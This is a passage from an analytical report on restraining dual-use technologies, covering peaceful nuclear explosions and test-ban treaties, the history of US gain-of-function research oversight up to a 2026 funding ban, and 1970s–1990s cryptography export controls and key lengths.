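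Using explosions to extract natural gas looked more promising. In December 1967 the Gasbuggy test set off a 29-kiloton explosion about 1,300 metres under New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* reports that gas production rose to six to eight times the previous rate. However, the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen.

The first Soviet peaceful explosion, Chagan, closely resembled Sedan. In January 1965 engineers set off a 140-kiloton device in a dry river bed in Kazakhstan, making a crater 408 metres wide that filled with the spring melt. The lake was still supplying water for cattle in the 1990s. About a fifth of the radioactive products escaped, and American and Japanese monitors detected some of them over Japan.

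In September 1966 a 30-kiloton nuclear explosion put out a gas-well fire in Uzbekistan that had resisted other methods for nearly three years. The fire went out 23 seconds after the blast. Later projects were less successful. In 1971 Soviet engineers fired three devices in a row to test a plan for a canal that would carry northern river water to the Volga, but the waterlogged sides slumped and left a trench only 10–15 metres deep. Near Astrakhan they made 15 salt caverns, mostly to store liquid fuel from a gas field. Six that stood empty began to close up, and five of those flooded.

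### Cleaner explosions, better bombs

Fallout was partly a by-product hazard, and designers reduced it considerably by getting more of the energy from fusion. Livermore, the weapons laboratory behind Plowshare, developed a digging device that would release fewer fission products than a 20-ton fission explosion, according to Nordyke, a former director there. The blast itself was a core-capability hazard, because the device had to move rock to be useful.

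Efforts to reduce the first hazard made the second worse. To make cleaner devices, the laboratories had to test new designs, and learning to build better digging devices also helps with designing weapons. Although Plowshare was a civil programme, the Department of Energy lists 15 of its 27 tests as device development, the kind of work a test ban was supposed to stop.

By 1958, when the United States wanted a test ban to allow peaceful explosions, diplomats had noticed that these explosions could also test new weapon designs. They could forbid measuring instruments, but designers might still learn whether a new idea had worked from the size of the blast or a little debris. If each country instead set aside finished devices before the ban, nobody could use cleaner ones developed later. Inspectors could open each device, but they would then learn how to build it. The United States accepted full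 inspection in 1961, but the talks ended in January 1962 without a treaty.

The 1963 treaty allowed underground weapons tests but restricted nuclear excavation by prohibiting any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country where it took place. The AEC interpreted this loosely enough to continue making craters in Nevada, but its chairman told senators that digging a canal through a small country would require changing the treaty.

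### A service without the device

The NPT tried to separate the benefit from the hazard by controlling who held the device. Members that promise not to acquire nuclear weapons also give up all other "nuclear explosive devices", whatever their purpose. In return, Article V promises them the benefits of peaceful explosions, with a nuclear-weapon state supplying and firing the device. The United States proposed this partly to win over reluctant countries such as India, Argentina and Brazil.

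This arrangement was sensible, since a country that wants a harbour does not need to know how to build a bomb, but no country ever used it. The IAEA opened an office for peaceful explosions and held five technical meetings between 1970 and 1976, and several countries studied projects with American help. Australia had considered using nuclear explosives to dig a harbour on its north-west coast, but dropped the plan in 1969, before the NPT took effect, because the economic case was too weak.

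India never joined the NPT, but its representatives attended the agency's meetings and expressed interest in using explosions to mine copper. On 18 May 1974 India set off a device in the Rajasthan desert and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion experiment", meant to study broken rock and the containment of radioactivity. These were real research questions that American and Soviet engineers had also studied. But the test also showed that India could make a bomb, which alarmed nuclear exporters. Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientists, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb. His admission settled the question of India's intent, which inspectors could not have determined from the crater.

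### The 1976 treaty

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. This left a loophole, because either country could set off a larger explosion away from its test sites and call it peaceful. The two countries closed the loophole with the *PNE Treaty* (1976), which applies the same limit to any single peaceful explosion.

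The two governments agreed that several devices fired together could total up to 1,500 kilotons, which the Soviet Union wanted for its canal. If the total exceeded 150 kilotons, observers from the other country could put instruments in the ground to measure each explosion separately. According to a U.S. Department of State document, the larger the group, the easier it would be to hide an extra device. The governments also agreed that testing a new explosive did not count as a peaceful use and had to take place at a weapons test site.

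This was practical because observers only had to measure the size of a blast, and its purpose mattered much less. It could not have worked under a complete ban, because even a small explosion might have given one country knowledge that the others had given up. The treaty took effect in December 1990, after both programmes had ended, and neither country ever carried out a peaceful explosion large enough to require the measurements.

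### The test ban and China's clause

When talks on a complete test ban resumed in the late 1970s, the two countries had swapped positions. The United States now opposed any exception for peaceful explosions, and the Soviet Union wanted one. In November 1977 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev gave way and offered to suspend peaceful explosions for as long as a test ban lasted. The talks failed for other reasons, and Soviet engineers continued the explosions until 1988.

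China, which had shown no earlier interest in peaceful explosions, took up the cause in the final negotiations from 1994 to 1996. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals "cannot abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology". Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks, recalls that most delegates at first took this for a bargaining chip, but became less sure as China continued to devote effort and prestige to it.

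Iran suggested allowing a peaceful explosion if four-fifths of the members approved. Some delegations liked this because they thought the condition would never be met. Campaigners objected that weapons laboratories could then justify research on "peaceful" devices as a way to meet it, and they persuaded enough governments to block the idea. The objection was a good one, since the research would have been dangerous even if no explosion was ever approved.

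Canada, which rejected peaceful nuclear explosions altogether, then worked out a compromise with China. Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits weapons tests and "any other nuclear explosion". Under Article VIII, any member can ask a review conference, due ten years after the treaty takes effect, to consider allowing peaceful explosions underground. If the conference agrees by consensus, it can recommend an amendment, which also needs consensus and must rule out any military benefit. *Article VIII*, an American commentary on the clause, states that the United States knows of no way to rule out such a benefit. The compromise let China tell its public that the option was still open, while everyone else could be fairly confident that nobody would ever use it.

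The treaty is still not in force because all 44 countries it names must ratify it first. Of these, the United States and China have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* says the ban will apply when the treaty "eventually enters into force". The NPT forbids all members except the five recognised nuclear powers to have nuclear explosive devices. No treaty in force completely bars those five from a contained peaceful explosion on their own soil, but all five have signed the test ban.

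### Why governments gave it up

Contamination is a good explanation for the end of nuclear digging, because blasting a crater breaks the surface and releases some radioactivity with the rock. It is less convincing for deep explosions, because by the last American gas test, in 1973, designers had cut tritium so far that they expected the gas to give customers a dose less than 1% of what they received from natural background radiation.

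The public still did not want the gas. In 1974 voters in Colorado, where two of the three gas tests had taken place, amended the state constitution to require their approval for any further nuclear explosion. Soviet citizens had no such say and seldom knew what was happening near their homes. This probably helps explain why the Soviet programme lasted 15 years longer, although Soviet ministries also worried less about costs.

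By 1974 the American gas tests had cost about $82 million, and the Department of Energy's history reports an estimate that 25 years of production would recover only 15–40% of that. A mature industry might have done better than these experiments, but it would have needed explosions at hundreds of wells, and companies doubted that the public would accept them.

Conventional alternatives further weakened the case for peaceful nuclear explosions. Hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, did the same job as Gasbuggy without radioactivity and now produces most American gas. Nordyke thinks conventional American techniques might also have closed the runaway Soviet wells. Nothing could substitute for a nuclear explosion as such, but customers wanted gas, canals and storage, which they could usually get in other ways.

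Soviet experience supports this view. Nordyke judges several uses successful, including two deep explosions that made room for toxic factory waste, and is puzzled that the ministries did not repeat them elsewhere. His information comes largely from the Russian atomic ministry, which had reason to present its work favourably. If the results had been as good as it reported, other factories would probably have asked for the same method of disposal. Deep-rock mapping is the main exception. Geologists had used chemical explosions to map the crust to a depth of 30–40 km. Nuclear explosions let them reach 200–300 km, and they used them almost every year until 1984.

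The similarity to weapons tests mattered most at the end. It explains why negotiators refused an exception for peaceful explosions in 1996, and why the Soviet Union stopped when it did. Mikhail Gorbachev included peaceful explosions in his 1989 moratorium on weapons tests, when some of the uses still had supporters in the ministries. That was real restraint, though the Soviet Union was giving up little by then. The similarity had little to do with the American decision, because Plowshare ended while the United States was still testing weapons regularly.

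Governments gave up peaceful nuclear explosions mainly because the returns were poor and there were good alternatives. The change of sides between 1958 and 1977 fits this explanation, since each government defended the explosions while it expected to benefit from them and opposed them when it did not. Governments have been much less willing to give up uranium enrichment, which also brings a country close to a bomb but has a large and lasting civil use.

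## Gain-of-function research: from voluntary pauses to a funding ban

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier transmission. Engineers could give up peaceful nuclear explosions because their customers had other ways to get gas and canals, but virologists disagree about whether they have another way to get what they want from these experiments. The United States pays for much of this research. Since the 1970s, control there has moved from voluntary pauses by scientists to a ban on federal funding for the most dangerous experiments.

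Most viruses that make people ill once infected only animals. Wendy Barclay, in *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research*, argues that health systems can prepare better if scientists trace the steps by which an animal virus could start to spread among people. The most direct way to test whether a bird flu virus could take those steps is to alter it and see whether it spreads. If it does, the laboratory has learned what would make the virus more dangerous, but only by creating a more dangerous version, so the hazard is part of the core capability.

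The term also covers a lot of harmless work, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin. The dispute is about a small subset of experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious in people. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found broad agreement that this subset is risky, but no such agreement on how far the work has led directly to vaccines or treatments.

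### Accidents, theft and publication

A laboratory accident is the danger people discuss most. In 2003 and 2004, laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught SARS, a severe respiratory disease, at work. The Beijing infections spread outside the laboratory and killed one researcher's mother. In 1977, a flu strain almost identical to one from the 1950s reappeared and spread worldwide. It probably came from a laboratory stock or a vaccine trial.

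Somebody could also release a pathogen on purpose. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, but he died before he could be tried. Filters and sealed cabinets do little to stop an employee who has access to the pathogens, so laboratories also vet their staff and track their samples.

Neither precaution helps once a journal has published the result. Nobody can recall the paper, and a reader in another country can try to repeat the work. That still takes skill and equipment, but both have become more common.

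### Asilomar

Biologists first faced a problem of this kind in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

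In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. Physical precautions included air filters and sealed cabinets. As a biological precaution, geneticists would use host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and by 1976 they had a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients the human gut does not supply. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines that year.

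The fears turned out to be exaggerated. Tests showed that laboratory *E. coli* rarely survived in people, and NIH scientists found that a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious when bacteria carried its DNA than in its normal viral form. NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. The guidelines still exist, but NIH (2026) has proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces the administrative burden on low-risk work.

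Asilomar, often cited as proof that scientists can govern themselves, was an easier case than the later ones because the hazard was largely a by-product. Geneticists wanted copies of a gene, which a weakened bacterium can still make. But a virologist who wants to know whether a virus can spread through the air cannot use a strain that is unable to spread. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so they never had to decide what to do about deliberate misuse.

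### The ferret experiments

By late 2011 doctors knew of fewer than 600 people who had caught the bird flu H5N1, nearly all of them from birds. About 60% had died, although mild cases probably went unnoticed. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made viruses derived from H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch and pass on flu much as people do. None of the ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air died of them.

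Both teams wanted to publish. Supporters said the work settled an important argument, since some experts had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread this way. They said it also showed health officials which changes to watch for in wild birds. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to print the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had never made such a request before.

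The idea was to send the details privately to people who needed them, but nobody could work out who should qualify or how to prevent leaks. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing everything after a delay. The American board reviewed revised papers in March and changed its advice, voting unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. Both came out in full by the end of June.

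The Dutch government turned to export law. It told Fouchier that sending his paper to an American journal counted as exporting dual-use technology and required a licence. He applied under protest and got one. A court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court later set that ruling aside on procedural grounds. Export law was slightly more effective than the advisory board because Fouchier had to wait for permission, but it did not change what he published.

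In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible. They kept it up for a year, then declared that the benefits outweighed the risks and that work could resume in countries with suitable rules. The researchers who called the pause also decided when it had achieved its purpose, and it did not satisfy critics outside the field.

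### From the 2014 pause to the 2024 policy

The government imposed the next pause. In the summer of 2014, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH building. That October, the White House stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS (a disease related to SARS) more transmissible or more harmful. The pause halted 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

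The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them. If a project was likely to create a more dangerous version of a virus that could already spread widely and kill many people, a panel from across the department would weigh its risks and benefits. By early 2023 the panel had reviewed three projects.

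That number may be low because very few scientists do such work or because NIH forwarded too little of it. Outsiders could not tell, because they never saw the projects that NIH decided not to send. NIH did not send the panel the bat coronavirus experiments it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation, because it judged that the viruses were not known to infect people. In one experiment, an altered virus made mice sicker than the original had. NIH complained in 2021 that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said that the viruses were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have been its source. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic started with an infected animal or in a laboratory.

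In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS define its terms more clearly and publish more about its reviews. HHS had done neither by December 2025, according to GAO.

A broader policy, issued in May 2024, would have widened the list of pathogens and made universities responsible for more of the initial screening. It never really took effect, because on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, 2025). That left researchers unsure which rules applied. The office missed its September deadline (Reason, 2025), and the replacement arrived more than ten months late.

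The order took effect on existing projects much sooner. In *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025), a notice issued that June, NIH said it would end support for dangerous work by foreign organisations in "countries of concern" or in countries with poor oversight, and suspend the rest. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) stopped accepting applications for such work. Forty projects that NIH suspended are still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*. Tuberculosis is an unlikely cause of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some other projects that NIH stopped studied antibodies and did not use a pathogen directly.

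### What the July 2026 policy bans

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research meets the definition if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The table lists each outcome with an ordinary reason for studying it.

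| Outcome | Why a scientist might study it |
|---|---|
| Making an agent more harmful | To learn why some strains cause severe disease |
| Weakening immunity or a vaccine's effect | To check whether a vaccine will still work on new variants |
| Resisting drugs or escaping detection | To find out how soon a new drug might fail |
| Becoming more stable, transmissible or easy to disperse | To judge which animal viruses could cause a pandemic |
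| Infecting new hosts or tissues | To learn which animal viruses could infect people |
| Making a host population more susceptible | To breed mice that can catch a human disease, for drug tests |
| Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent | To learn why the 1918 flu killed so many people |

The seven outcomes closely follow a list in a 2012 American policy, which covered only 15 pathogens and toxins and required extra review. The new policy covers any microorganism or toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or materials, and it replaces the review with a ban.

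Since almost any microbe now qualifies, whether research is covered depends mostly on the phrase about societal consequences. The government defines these as substantial harm to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment, and its examples include a surge of patients that disrupts hospitals and lost trade in an important farm product. The harm can also come from information. There is no threshold in deaths or dollars, and the word "could" requires only a low probability. Unlike a list, this definition can cover a pathogen nobody has discovered yet, but two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether drug-resistant tuberculosis meets it.

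The policy is also unclear about benefits. Its opening section describes research that nobody should do "in any circumstance". But a footnote to the definition calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the negative consequences. If reviewers do that weighing while deciding whether a project is dangerous, the policy is a cost-benefit test rather than an absolute ban.

Research that is only "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research can still get federal money after a review. The classification depends on how likely experts would think one of the outcomes is. Scientists can go ahead if the outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely. They need a review if the likelihood is "non-trivial", and they cannot have federal money if the risk is "substantial". The government attaches no numbers to these words.

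To pass the review, scientists must change the experiment so that it does not produce the dangerous outcome. The policy specifically rules out plans for doing the dangerous version safely. In effect, the government will fund this kind of research only where the hazard can be separated from the research itself.

### Reviews, audits and penalties

A single review body for the whole government will examine these projects, normally within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. Its members will include biologists, doctors, and specialists in ethics, law enforcement and national security. The government must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The body can only make recommendations, and the funding agency makes the final decision. The policy calls the body an independent third party, which overstates its independence because the funding agencies set it up and its members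 include government officials. It is still more independent than the old arrangement, in which NIH decided which of its own projects needed closer review.

Most projects will never get that far. The lead scientist declares in writing whether a project might qualify, and a university official certifies the declaration. Universities must also set up a committee of at least five experts to assess doubtful projects. Each year, the review body may randomly check up to 25% of the declarations that say a project does not qualify. If it checked 25% every year, a scientist who filed one false declaration a year would have about a 76% chance of having at least one checked within five years (1 − 0.75⁵), though the auditors would still have to notice the problem.

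If an experiment unexpectedly produces something that may meet the definition, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. Failing to recognise such a result is punishable, and so is failing to report it. Scientists and institutions can lose their current grants and up to five years of federal life-science funding. New grants will also make compliance "material" to payment. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who deceive it. Because the penalties for misjudging words like "substantial" are so heavy, a cautious university may well avoid the whole area.

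### Mirror organisms and computer designs

A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the ban. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had wanted to build one, warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that the natural predators of bacteria might be unable to eat it. Nobody can make one yet. According to 虎嗅网, no government had passed a law against such work, and some scientists think a ban is premature.

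The ban on living mirror cells looks like one of the easier ones in the policy. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can build them without a mirror cell. For now, few benefits clearly depend on the whole organism, and no laboratory or industry has to give up an existing use.

Purely computational research is exempt from the policy unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. A scientist may use software to design a new biological agent, but must comply once the project includes plans to make it. The exemption is understandable, since much of modern biology depends on such software, but it leaves a gap because a harmful design is information, and the government's own definition recognises that information can be a hazard. Under another provision, the White House science office will set up a group to monitor developments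 where biology meets artificial intelligence, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

Anyone turning a design into an organism usually has to order DNA, and suppliers can check what they sell. On 13 November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, NIH told its grant holders to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy, starting in July 2027. A rule for benchtop DNA synthesizers follows that October. The DNA supply is a promising place to apply controls, but these rules bind only customers who spend federal money, and benchtop synthesizers will make it easier to avoid outside suppliers.

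### Federal money only

The gain-of-function ban has the same limit. A company that takes no federal money can legally do the experiments the government will no longer fund, as long as it obeys other laws, such as the requirement to register before handling certain dangerous pathogens. The White House acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would take an act of Congress. A university with any federal life-science money must screen all of its projects and report privately funded ones that might count as gain-of-function research under the policy. The policy is only advice for other institutions, although ignoring it may hurt their chances of getting federal money later.

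Section 1 gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, but section 4 gives them 120. Section 4 is more specific and largely resolves the conflict. Counting from 20 July, the review body was due by 18 October 2026 and guidance for research institutions by 17 November. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees, and agencies have until then to put the new conditions into grants and contracts. The 180 days in section 1 probably refer to this later deadline. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, also uses the 120-day deadline for guidance. Some news reports give 26 October for the review body because they count from 28 July, when the White House released the policy.

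Universities were still waiting for the guidance on 16 November, the date of the latest entry in Harvard Medical School's list. By then NIH had issued its July notice, the draft biosafety policy and the rules on buying DNA, but nothing explaining how it would apply the ban. It is unclear whether any agency met the 17 November deadline. The projects stay suspended until both the guidance and the review body are in place.

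### Supporters and critics

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit American prohibition on research that could endanger many lives. He has also argued that agencies should no longer oversee themselves. The record since 2017 supports him on that point. The review panel saw three projects in five years, all chosen by the agency that wanted to fund them, so it provided little oversight.

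The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are too broad and that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in "facilities and training" to make the research safe (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Training would reduce accidents, but it would not stop someone from misusing a published paper.

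Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. 虎嗅网 reports that she also says scientists run experiments because they cannot predict the results, so they may not know in advance that they will break the rules. The government partly allows for this by asking what results experts would expect, but it also makes scientists punishable for overlooking an unexpected result.

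Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter control for more than a decade, thinks the ban's wording leaves so much open that it could turn out too loose or too strict. His criticism is more worrying than Gronvall's because he wants the policy to succeed. The tuberculosis suspensions suggest that the ban is more likely to be too strict at first, though the guidance could correct that.

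### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

Lipsitch was also on one side of the best-known attempt to put numbers on the danger. In 2014 he and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, started from four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of work in American high-containment laboratories, a rate of 0.2% a year for each laboratory. They then took the chance that one infected worker would set off widespread transmission to be between 5% and 60%:

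0.2% × 5% = 0.01%

0.2% × 60% = 0.12%

They therefore put the chance of a pandemic at roughly 0.01–0.1% for each year that one laboratory worked on a virulent, transmissible flu virus. They thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The upper figure corresponds to a virus that infects about a third of the world and keeps the 60% death rate of the known H5N1 cases. The expected toll came to between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (Multiplying the lowest figures throughout would give 200.)

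Fouchier replied in 2015 that general accident records did not apply to his laboratory, where staff worked with sealed cabinets, were vaccinated and could take antiviral drugs. He reduced the probability to account for each precaution and concluded that his research would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is at least 3 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply.

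Fouchier was right that a rate averaged over many laboratories and pathogens may not fit a particularly careful one. But no laboratory has run long enough to support a figure like 33 billion years, and multiplying the effects of the precautions assumes that they fail independently, which they often don't. In 2014 a CDC laboratory sent another laboratory a sample of a fairly mild bird flu that turned out to contain H5N1. Workers who don't know what is in a tube may skip several precautions at once.

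The higher estimates are also shaky, because they depend on four infections and on the assumption that a virus that spreads between ferrets would spread between people and stay deadly. A much longer NIH-commissioned study, finished in 2016, compared altered strains with natural ones because the data on human error were too poor to establish the absolute risk.

Even if the real risk were a hundredth of that implied by Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure of 2,000 deaths, the expected toll would be 20 deaths a year from one laboratory, mostly among people who never agreed to the risk. Supporters would need to show benefits at least that large, and GAO's finding suggests that they would struggle to do so. Some benefits may be hard to trace, however, because a vaccine usually draws on many kinds of research.

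### Could safer experiments answer the question?

Lipsitch has long argued that scientists can learn most of what they need in safer ways, such as by using weakened strains or harmless particles that carry only a virus's surface protein. Scientists can use these to test whether the protein lets a virus into human cells and whether a vaccine blocks it, which is often all a vaccine developer needs. They cannot use them to test whether the complete virus would spread between animals through the air.

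In loss-of-function studies, researchers take a strain that already spreads well, remove a property and see whether the virus stops spreading. If it does, the property is necessary in that strain, but a bird virus that acquired the same property might need several other changes before it started to spread. The method is not automatically safe, because researchers have to handle the original strain.

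Surveillance can detect dangerous viruses in nature without creating new ones, but only after they emerge, and sometimes much later. H5N1 probably reached American dairy cattle in late 2023, but scientists did not identify it there until March 2024. Surveillance is also more useful when scientists know which genetic changes to worry about, and gain-of-function experiments have contributed to that knowledge. Critics reply that a change that matters in one strain may do little in another, so a list of warning signs from the laboratory could mislead.

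How far the research can be separated from its hazard therefore depends on the question. Safer methods are usually enough for designing vaccines and testing drugs, but they give only indirect evidence of whether a particular animal virus could become a pandemic virus. Only the dangerous experiment comes close to answering that directly, and its results come from ferrets. The direct answer may also be worth less than it first appears, because health officials would want a vaccine and good surveillance for H5N1 whether or not the experiment succeeded.

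### Other countries

Some countries regulate the research itself, so it matters less who pays for it. In Britain, anyone who wants to modify a dangerous pathogen must get consent from the national safety regulator. Barclay thinks the country's cautious but open approach could be a model for others. Canada requires a licence for most laboratory work with human pathogens. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires approval or registration for higher-risk biotechnology research, though outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials apply it. Germany relies more on ethics committees at universities and institutes. Its national ethics council recommended a law in 2014, but parliament never passed one.

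No treaty fills the gaps left by the American funding ban. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons but permits research for peaceful purposes, and it has no inspectors like those who check nuclear material under the NPT. The United States can refuse to fund a foreign laboratory, and its new policy bars money for work in countries of concern, but other governments and private donors can pay instead. NIH helped to fund Fouchier's ferret experiments, but the American ban would not stop a Dutch team from doing similar work today with European money.

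## Strong cryptography to 2000: export controls and key escrow

Strong encryption needs only a computer and a method that anyone can look up, unlike gain-of-function experiments, which need a virus and a laboratory. The American government nevertheless tried to slow the spread of strong encryption from the 1970s to 2000. It pressured researchers and limited exports, then offered the public a strong cipher whose keys federal agencies would hold.

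### What makes encryption strong

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a secret number, so that only someone with the right key can read it. If the cipher is good, even an eavesdropper who knows exactly how it works has to try one key after another. Engineers measure key length in bits (binary digits), and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested about 830,000 keys a second on one $83,000 graphics computer. The table shows how long that machine would take to try every key of a given length.

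| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | Exported software after 1992 |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years | Data Encryption Standard, 1977 |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 46 billion years | Clipper chip, 1993 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | Netscape's browser for American customers |

A thief and a detective with a court order face these same odds. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress ordered, points out that encryption protects a company's secrets from foreign spies and also hides two terrorists' plans from the police. Users want encryption for its secrecy, so the hazard is part of its core capability.

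Until the 1970s two people who wanted to use a cipher first had to share a key, for instance by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to agree on a key over an open line, and a toy version takes only a few sums. Alice and Bob openly choose a prime number, 23, and a base, 5. Alice picks 6 as her secret number and Bob picks 15. Each raises 5 to the power of the secret number and sends the other the remainder after dividing by 23 (written "mod 23"):

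Alice sends 5⁶ mod 23 = 8

Bob sends 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19

Each then raises the number that arrived to the power of their own secret:

Alice computes 19⁶ mod 23 = 2

Bob computes 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

Both get 2 as their shared key, because both have in effect calculated 5 to the power of 6 × 15. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but needs one of the secret numbers to work out the key. Trying every possible secret number is easy with a prime as small as 23, but a prime several hundred digits long leaves far too many to try, and the known shortcuts are too slow on ordinary computers.

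Any computer can do these sums. Officials could hope to control the bomb through uranium, but no scarce material stands behind a Diffie-Hellman exchange.

### Pressure on researchers

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had dominated the field until then. In the late 1970s one of its employees unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Hellman's group at Stanford could break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead. The NSA also put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, but later lifted it.

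After bad publicity, the agency tried talking to academics instead. A study group proposed that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the scheme began in 1980. It was still running in 1996, when the National Research Council reported that the NSA had asked for only a few changes and that research did not seem to have suffered. Vermeer counts this as an early success, because academics and officials agreed that the security interest was legitimate. The scheme settled the quarrel, but there was little left to hold back, because Diffie and Hellman's method and RSA, a related system that three MIT researchers had devised in 1977, were already public.

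The NSA also influenced the first public cipher standard. In 1975 the government's standards bureau proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), based on an IBM design. The key shrank from 128 bits in IBM's original version to 56 in the final one, and critics suspected that the NSA wanted a cipher it could break. But some of the agency's other suggestions made DES stronger against a method of attack that few outsiders knew about. A congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely.

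Whatever the motive, a short key keeps out only the eavesdroppers who can't afford to search every possible key. In 1977 a petty thief could not search 72,000 trillion keys, but a rich government might have been able to build a machine that could. This is a crude way to keep out criminals while letting an intelligence agency in, and it stops working as computers get cheaper.

### Encryption as a munition

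American law treated encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a licence from the State Department to sell them abroad. The department could take as long as it liked, and no court could review its decision.

Officials relaxed the rules for some users and purposes. Banks could get strong encryption for financial transactions. Products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering came under looser rules because they hid nothing from an eavesdropper. The distinction was sensible, but programs often use the same algorithm for these checks and for keeping messages secret. Kerberos, a system for checking who is logging in, contained a small amount of code that could also keep messages secret. According to the National Research Council, most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all of its encryption code to avoid trouble.

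In 1992 the government and a software trade group agreed that mass-market programs could be exported fairly easily if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. The government also capped the numbers that programs used to exchange keys at 512 bits. These numbers have to be much longer than ordinary keys because mathematicians know faster ways to attack them than trying every possibility. The Council's committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

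In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. The work took eight days. An MIT student needed the same time with one machine. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) cites a group of leading cryptographers who concluded that 40-bit keys offered "virtually no protection" against this kind of attack.

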